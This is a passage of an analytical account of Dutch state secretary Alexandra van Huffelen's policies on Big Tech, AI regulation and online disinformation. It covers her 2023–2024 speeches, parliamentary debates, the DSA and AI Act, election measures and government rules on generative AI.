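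The exchange also shows a limit of her comparison with the fossil fuel industry. Oil companies denied that their product was dangerous, whereas OpenAI's leaders were publicly warning of dangers greater than most of those that worried her.

### Taming the companies

Van Huffelen was proud of a January 2023 New York Times article on how the Dutch were taming Big Tech, and disliked only the comparison with David and Goliath. She said she wanted to tame the companies, not bring them down or get into a cage with "those guys". She had used the same verb in Austin, where her subject was "Dutch Value-Driven Policy Design to Tame Big Tech", according to NBSO Texas' *The Dutch innovation at South by South West*.

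Taming, as she described it, begins with a thorough assessment of a product such as a word processor, a social media platform or a virtual-reality headset. The assessors examine what happens to people's data, why users see certain content and whether children have enough protection. If the product falls short, the government talks to the company and demands improvements. She considered this method very suitable for AI services too.

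The results with older products were mixed. According to headlines collected by NL Times, TikTok promised in December 2022 to comply with Dutch and European privacy rules. The previous month, the government had threatened to stop using Facebook unless the platform handled private data better, and in February 2024 it was still considering whether to leave. A government is in a strong position when it can credibly threaten to stop using a product, but the Dutch government evidently found that hard even with a social network. ChatGPT had also reached millions of people directly, without the Dutch state buying anything.

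This may be why she valued supervision so highly. Playing on the proverb about speech and silence, she said that legislation and policy are "silver" and supervision is "gold". In Singapore she had asked for both responsible companies and enforced rules, and said it was "untested" whether the two could work together. The AI Act still largely lacked the supervision she valued most in April 2026, when the cabinet was only setting out its plans for it at the national level.

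Her second remedy was to depend less on the companies. She complained in Tilburg of "vendor lock-in", which makes it hard for customers to leave a supplier. She wanted room for open-source software, public commons like Wikipedia and public large language models, to support Dutch and European sovereignty. The government was already using Mastodon, a social network that no single company controls, and was helping to pay for PubHubs, an online environment run by public organisations and their users. She urged the students to develop a language model of their own but did not discuss what a competitive one would cost. According to Teng, Strier had warned in Singapore that the 500 most powerful supercomputers were in only 34 countries and that most of the world had no machine large enough to train a large model.

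She acted on this herself in January 2024, when she left X, Musk's platform. On 6 June 2024, four weeks before she left office, she opened the PublicSpaces Conference with a talk that again concerned public values. In the programme, *Opening talk with Alexandra van Huffelen*, PublicSpaces warned that the Netherlands should not give up its leading position on them. Dependence on American companies remained an issue in her next job, at Radboud University. In May 2026, NL Times listed under her name a report that Dutch universities and the government were working together to reduce this dependence.

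Her most ambitious proposal was an international centre that would research, test and regulate AI. She thought it should be in the Netherlands, perhaps in Tilburg. The IPCC only assesses research, but a centre that tests and regulates products would need real powers from its member states. That would make it more like the atomic energy agency that OpenAI's leaders had in mind. Van Huffelen did not say which states would join, what the centre could forbid or how it would relate to the supervisors under the AI Act.

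### Haverkort's response and the press

Boudewijn Haverkort, a Tilburg professor, replied to her at the ceremony. His speech was mostly about the university's own work on digitalisation, as Tilburg University had announced in *Dutch Minister Alexandra van Huffelen speaks on Digitalization at Opening Academic Year* (2023). In *Digital Sciences for Everyone / Digital for All*, Haverkort (2023) praised her commitment to AI for everyone and "not only for a small group of winners". He shared her concern about dependence on a few commercial providers, and announced that all Tilburg students would be able to learn about programming, algorithms and AI as part of their degree.

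Haverkort disagreed with Van Huffelen on one point, though he didn't present it as a disagreement. He said that people have to work hard to make the energy transition happen, whereas the digital transition is already here, is "almost autonomous", and can be shaped but not stopped. Van Huffelen had compared AI with climate change because governments had eventually imposed targets on an unwilling industry. If a handful of executives are deciding the pace of AI development, as she argued, it is not autonomous, and somebody could in principle slow it down. But Haverkort's view fits better with her proposals, since nearly all of them would steer AI and none would stop it. He wanted critical reflection to begin while engineers are still designing a system, earlier than the product tests she had in mind. He closed with a picture of a foxglove, *Digitalis purpurea*, which yields a heart medicine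 but can kill if misused.

Two other members of the caretaker cabinet also spoke about AI at universities that day. According to NL Times' *Dutch politicians warn about AI's threat in academic year opening speeches*, which drew on reporting by the news agency ANP, social affairs minister Karien van Gennip told students in Delft that only a strong government could realise the opportunities of AI without losing sight of people and ethics. Education minister Robbert Dijkgraaf said in Twente that no chatbot could match human creativity and resilience. ANP's coverage of Van Huffelen's speech included the "infinitely larger" challenge, her call for a United Nations approach, the biased images, the white men with their billions and the international centre, but left out her remarks on AGI.

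## Debates and cabinet papers on disinformation, elections and oversight

On 14 June 2023, a week after the panel in Singapore, two parliamentary committees questioned Van Huffelen about disinformation and online platforms. The debate ran out of time, so she answered the remaining questions by letter on 20 June and came back on 6 July, the day before the cabinet fell.

### Who decides what disinformation is

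The cabinet defined disinformation as misleading information that people spread deliberately, and usually covertly, to harm public debate, democratic processes, the knowledge economy or public health. Much of it is legal, but in Dekker-Abdulaziz and Van Huffelen's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2023), dated the day before the first debate, Van Huffelen explained that spreading it can lead to prosecution if the aim is, for example, to incite violence or hatred. She held throughout that the government should not decide what is reliable, and left that judgement mainly to journalists, fact-checkers and scientists.

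Van Haga, who led a small right-wing group, did not believe this. According to the Tweede Kamer's report of the June debate, he accused the cabinet of acting as a "Ministry of Truth" and of silencing critics during the coronavirus pandemic who later turned out to be right. He asked how "the current censorship" fitted with the constitution. Van Huffelen replied in the letter of 20 June that she emphatically rejected the term "censorship" (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2023).

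Van Haga's one concrete piece of evidence was that the Interior Ministry was a "trusted flagger" on several platforms, so the platforms prioritised its reports of misleading posts. Van Huffelen answered that the ministry used this status only for the election process and could not force a company to remove anything. According to the Tweede Kamer's report of the second debate, on 6 July she gave the example of a post the ministry had reported because it encouraged people to fill in two boxes on their ballot paper, which would have made their vote invalid.

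Few people would object to that report, but an official decided that the post was misleading, so Van Huffelen's principle is narrower than she made it sound. The government may point out a falsehood, and the platform then decides what to do about it. She also wrote that ministries could respond to false information when national security, elections or public health were at stake, and public health was the subject on which Van Haga distrusted the ministries.

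Jansen, of the far-right Forum for Democracy, raised the subtler objection that under the DSA a platform could leave a post online but hide it from almost everyone, so that its author believed he was free to criticise while nobody heard him. Answering a similar question from GroenLinks, Van Huffelen wrote that freedom of speech does not include a right to have an algorithm spread your message widely. That distinction is sound, since no newspaper has to print every letter it receives, but it doesn't address the secrecy that bothered Jansen. Unlike a newspaper's readers, who know that an editor has made a selection, the author of a hidden post may not know that anything has happened to it.

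Dekker-Abdulaziz, from Van Huffelen's own party, thought the government was doing too little. She asked why the cabinet left so much to citizens if disinformation was a form of manipulation. She also doubted that people who had already fallen for disinformation would trust the websites the government had set up to help them. Van Huffelen replied that libraries, museums and other organisations could reach different groups. This is plausible, but she gave no evidence that they reached people who had already fallen for disinformation.

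### What platforms had to do

Van Huffelen answered most questions by pointing to the Digital Services Act (DSA), which would apply to 19 very large platforms and search engines from 25 August 2023. They would have to remove illegal content, limit wider risks, give researchers access to data and offer at least one version of their service that does not base recommendations on a profile of the user. The European Commission could fine them up to six per cent of their worldwide turnover and ultimately ban them from the European market.

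Rajkowski, of the VVD, asked what this would change about algorithms that radicalise people. Researchers and a whistleblower had told her party that someone who opens a new account sees slightly more extreme videos each time, and within six steps hears that the government cannot be trusted. She wanted a European ban on that element of the algorithms. She said that supervisors were going to examine the algorithms, but that nobody had decided what they should look for.

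Van Huffelen disagreed that the law could do nothing. She said that an algorithm that constantly pushed extreme material might count as a systemic risk, in which case the platform would have to act. Users could also switch the algorithm off. She wanted to see how the DSA worked before adding bans. Waiting was reasonable because the law had not yet taken effect. But letting users switch off the algorithm is a weak remedy for radicalisation, because people being drawn in are probably the least likely to do it.

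Van Huffelen gave two conflicting answers on platform liability, both wrong. Slootweg, a Christian Democrat, asked whether his neighbour could hold a platform liable if an anonymous post about her caused her financial loss. "No, that's not possible", Van Huffelen said. A few minutes later she told another member that the DSA was meant to give platforms the same responsibilities as a newspaper, which is liable for what it prints. A platform is exempt from liability only if it doesn't know about the illegal material or removes it once it does, as she wrote on 20 June. She had explained this correctly earlier in the same debate, so the mistakes probably came from haste.

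She was much firmer about anonymity. Dekker-Abdulaziz proposed giving each user a token linked to something like a telephone number, so that banned users could not simply open a new account. Van Huffelen refused even to explore the idea. She objected that companies operating worldwide would have to keep databases of their users' identities, and she had pointed out in her letter that authoritarian governments track down and imprison dissidents. "You don't walk down the street wearing a name badge either", she told the committee. This position shows her priorities more clearly than any other she took in these debates, because she put privacy above easier enforcement against the wishes of her own party.

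Gündoğan, an independent member who had received death threats, brought generative AI into this argument. She said it was already hard to know who was behind an account, and soon people wouldn't know whether it was a human being. Van Huffelen agreed that the problem was very large but did not change her mind. Instead, she wanted to make platforms find and remove bots and make chatbots identify themselves. The second duty does not help against covert campaigns, because the people running them will not obey it.

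### Labels for AI-made content

Politicians had noticed early how convincing AI-generated text could be. At a debate on AI on 25 January 2023, Rajkowski said ChatGPT had written the entire opinion article that she and a colleague had published in that day's *AD* newspaper. By June, the VVD and D66 wanted watermarks, signals inside a text or image that identify it as AI-made. Dekker-Abdulaziz was also worried that generative AI attributed invented quotations to real newspapers.

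Van Huffelen agreed that people should know whether they were dealing with a real person or with AI, and said the draft AI Act contained a duty to tell them. She said there was "no watertight solution" yet for marking all AI-generated content, and that researchers were still studying how much of it could be marked. When Dekker-Abdulaziz asked whether the company that generates the content would have to label it, as well as the platform that shows it, Van Huffelen said this was not yet settled.

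Van Weerdenburg, of the Freedom Party (PVV), thought that users were already flagging disinformation themselves. She had recently seen a picture on Twitter of black smoke above the Pentagon. Below it was a "community note" in which other users explained that AI had generated the image. Van Huffelen agreed that such notes could work well. But they depend on somebody noticing the fake, and a note that appears an hour later doesn't help people who have already shared the picture.

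Asked in The Hague whether AI would put the fight against disinformation under great pressure, Van Huffelen said that models like ChatGPT could help generate and spread misinformation. She welcomed developers' sense of responsibility, but said that the many worrying signals, some from developers themselves, made regulation all the more necessary. Eight days earlier in Singapore, she had ridiculed companies that warned about their own products. The two remarks are compatible, since a company's warnings can be right even if its behaviour is inconsistent with them, but she did not explain which of the developers' worries she shared.

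She also said "misinformation" here rather than "disinformation", which the cabinet defines as requiring an intent to deceive. A chatbot that invents a newspaper quotation has no such intent, and if it gives the quotation to one user in a private conversation, there is no post for anyone to flag, label or hide. Most of the measures Van Huffelen defended in June and July were designed for people who spread falsehoods on social media, so they help much less with a chatbot's errors than with people who use AI to spread falsehoods.

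### Elections

Thirteen days before the national election of 22 November 2023, the first since ChatGPT's release, De Jonge set out the risks in the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Brief van de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2023). He signed alone, but he wrote the part on next steps, including the passage on generative AI, on Van Huffelen's behalf as well as his own. They warned that people could misuse the technology to produce disinformation on a large scale and undermine democracy. They doubted whether the government could keep track of it well enough, and promised to investigate whether the policy had to change.

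This was a concern about the future. De Jonge reported no signs of large-scale disinformation campaigns around the provincial elections of March 2023, and called the Dutch system robust, partly because voters fill in their ballots by hand. More immediately, X had closed the portal through which the ministry reported misleading posts, so the ministry had lost its status as a trusted flagger there. Van Huffelen wanted to question the company about the consequences before the election. A company could end the arrangement at any time, which makes Van Haga's fear of state control look exaggerated but also means the government could rely little on the arrangement.

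On 17 June 2024, two weeks before she left office, Van Huffelen and De Jonge announced what they called a firm package of new measures. By then they were more specific about AI, writing in *Voortgangsbrief Rijksbrede strategie voor de effectieve aanpak van desinformatie* (Van Huffelen and De Jonge, 2024) that it could make disinformation faster to produce and more believable, help foreign states translate their campaigns well, and adapt messages to individual people. They cited a campaign by actors in China that had used AI-generated material and was aimed partly at members of parliament. They also cited a 2022 study in which people found it hard to tell synthetic faces from real ones and trusted the synthetic ones more. Both are evidence that AI can deceive people, but neither measures whether it changes votes.

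The two ministers also cautioned that disinformation and misinformation made up only a very small part of what most people read and watched, and that constant warnings could lead people to distrust accurate information as well. They wanted citizens to be critical without becoming cynical. This is in some tension with the opening of the same letter, which calls disinformation a great risk to free and open debate, although even rare disinformation can do damage if it reaches the right people at the right moment.

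Much of the package consisted of further study. The cabinet had wanted a place for citizens to report disinformation since December 2022, and eighteen months later it announced a further step in exploring the idea. Fact-checkers received an extra subsidy. The most novel proposal was that large platforms should use generative AI against disinformation, for example through "pro-social chatbots" that give users background knowledge or summaries of journalism and research. The ministers did not discuss what would happen if these chatbots made mistakes. Van Huffelen had left the selection of reliable information to journalists and scientists, but the chatbots would shift much of that work to a model and the company that trained it.

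They expected the AI Act to help. It classes systems that influence how people vote as high-risk, requires labels on deepfakes, and bans AI that manipulates people with techniques they cannot notice. In October 2025, ahead of the next general election, the Dutch data protection authority tested four chatbots as voting aids. It found that they named the same two parties, the PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA, as the best match far too often, whatever the user's views, and it advised people not to use chatbots for this purpose. This influence came from voters asking an ordinary product for advice, and was less deliberate than a campaign by a foreign state or trolls. The 2024 strategy offered these voters little help.

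### Foundation models

In the autumn of 2023 the dispute moved from platforms to AI models. Negotiators in Brussels still had to decide how the AI Act should treat foundation models, the large models on which many applications are built. In a short plenary debate on 18 October, published as the Tweede Kamer's *Telecomraad (informeel) 23-24 oktober 2023* (2023), Van Weerdenburg tabled a motion asking the government to seek a narrow definition of general-purpose AI. She wanted the law to focus on the risks of applications instead of "the technology and models as such".

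There is a good argument for a narrow definition. A general-purpose model has no single use, so the company that turns it into a medical adviser knows far more about the danger to patients than the model's maker does. A narrow definition also spares smaller developers paperwork.

Van Huffelen advised against the motion. She said developers build other systems on top of foundation models, as OpenAI had done with ChatGPT, and need to know how the model works to build responsibly. The cabinet therefore wanted a broad definition, transparency, and attention to the risks of both the models and the systems based on them. Van Weerdenburg had also asked for good information along the supply chain, so the two agreed on part of the remedy. But rules for applications alone cannot guarantee that information, because a small Dutch company that rents access to an American model cannot inspect it. A fault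 in the model may affect every product built on it.

The final AI Act is closer to Van Huffelen's position. It imposes transparency duties on general-purpose models and requires developers of the largest models to reduce those models' risks. Van Huffelen and De Jonge noted that these risks can include the use of a model to spread disinformation. The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them with fines only from August 2026, more than two years after Van Huffelen left office.

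### The rapid response team

In another motion on 18 October, Rajkowski and Dekker-Abdulaziz asked the government to investigate whether an advisory body could help it respond to developments in AI that couldn't wait for legislation. Van Huffelen supported the idea and left the motion to the chamber's judgement. She said that, after a meeting at the Catshuis, the prime minister's official residence, the cabinet was designing a "rapid response team", with input from several ministries, scientists and non-governmental organisations. The team would advise the government and could also "intervene" quickly where necessary.

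Van Huffelen's promise of a new team with more than an advisory role was a change of course. In the debate of January 2023, nine months earlier, Van Weerdenburg had demanded a centre to coordinate the work on AI, as the WRR had recommended, and complained that the cabinet was walking in circles "with the state secretary for Digitalisation in front". Adriaansens had answered that no separate centre was needed because a committee of civil servants, the Netherlands AI Coalition with its roughly 500 members, and the new directorate at the data protection authority already coordinated the work.

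Van Huffelen did not say what the team could do. The motion asked only for advice, although she spoke as if it had also suggested intervention. The Dutch government can compel a company only if a law gives it the power, so a team acting before the legislation was ready would have had to use persuasion or existing law, such as the privacy rules that the data protection authority already enforced. New Dutch rules were not an obvious solution either, because Adriaansens had argued in January that going further than the rest of the EU, even to protect human rights, would harm the country in the long run.

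The team was therefore a good way to address the problem of speed, but it did not solve the problem of power. It might still have helped to spot trouble early and tell ministers which existing law applied. Van Huffelen and De Jonge did not include the team when they listed their measures against AI-made disinformation in June 2024.

In January, Rajkowski, speaking for the Party for the Animals as well as the VVD, had also raised the longer-term question of how developers could build in "value alignment", so that advanced AI would always act on values that people consider important. She said that ethical guidance had to come first and that companies should not simply be free to put such technology on the market. Keeping capable systems to human values is also the central problem for researchers who fear a loss of control, though Rajkowski did not mention catastrophe. A team that reacts quickly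 to incidents would help little with this problem, because alignment has to succeed before the system is in use.

### The government's own rules

The cabinet had more power over its own staff than over the public, because as a customer the government could refuse a product. On 11 December 2023 it adopted a provisional position on generative AI for central government. In principle, civil servants could not use tools such as ChatGPT without a government contract, because the suppliers generally could not show that they complied with privacy and copyright law. Suppliers therefore had to prove compliance first, much as Van Huffelen had wanted for the whole market when she compared AI with medicines. The next cabinet relaxed the rule in April 2025 and allowed generative AI under conditions, including a prior risk assessment.

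The government-wide vision followed on 18 January 2024, slightly later than Van Huffelen had promised in the October debate. Its six lines of action were cooperation, monitoring developments, legislation, knowledge and skills, innovation, and supervision. To reduce the risk of disinformation, the cabinet wanted to help make tests for AI models, such as tests for bias, publicly available. These could give Dutch schools and companies some of the information about foundation models that Van Huffelen was seeking in Brussels, and the government could start on them without waiting for the AI Act.
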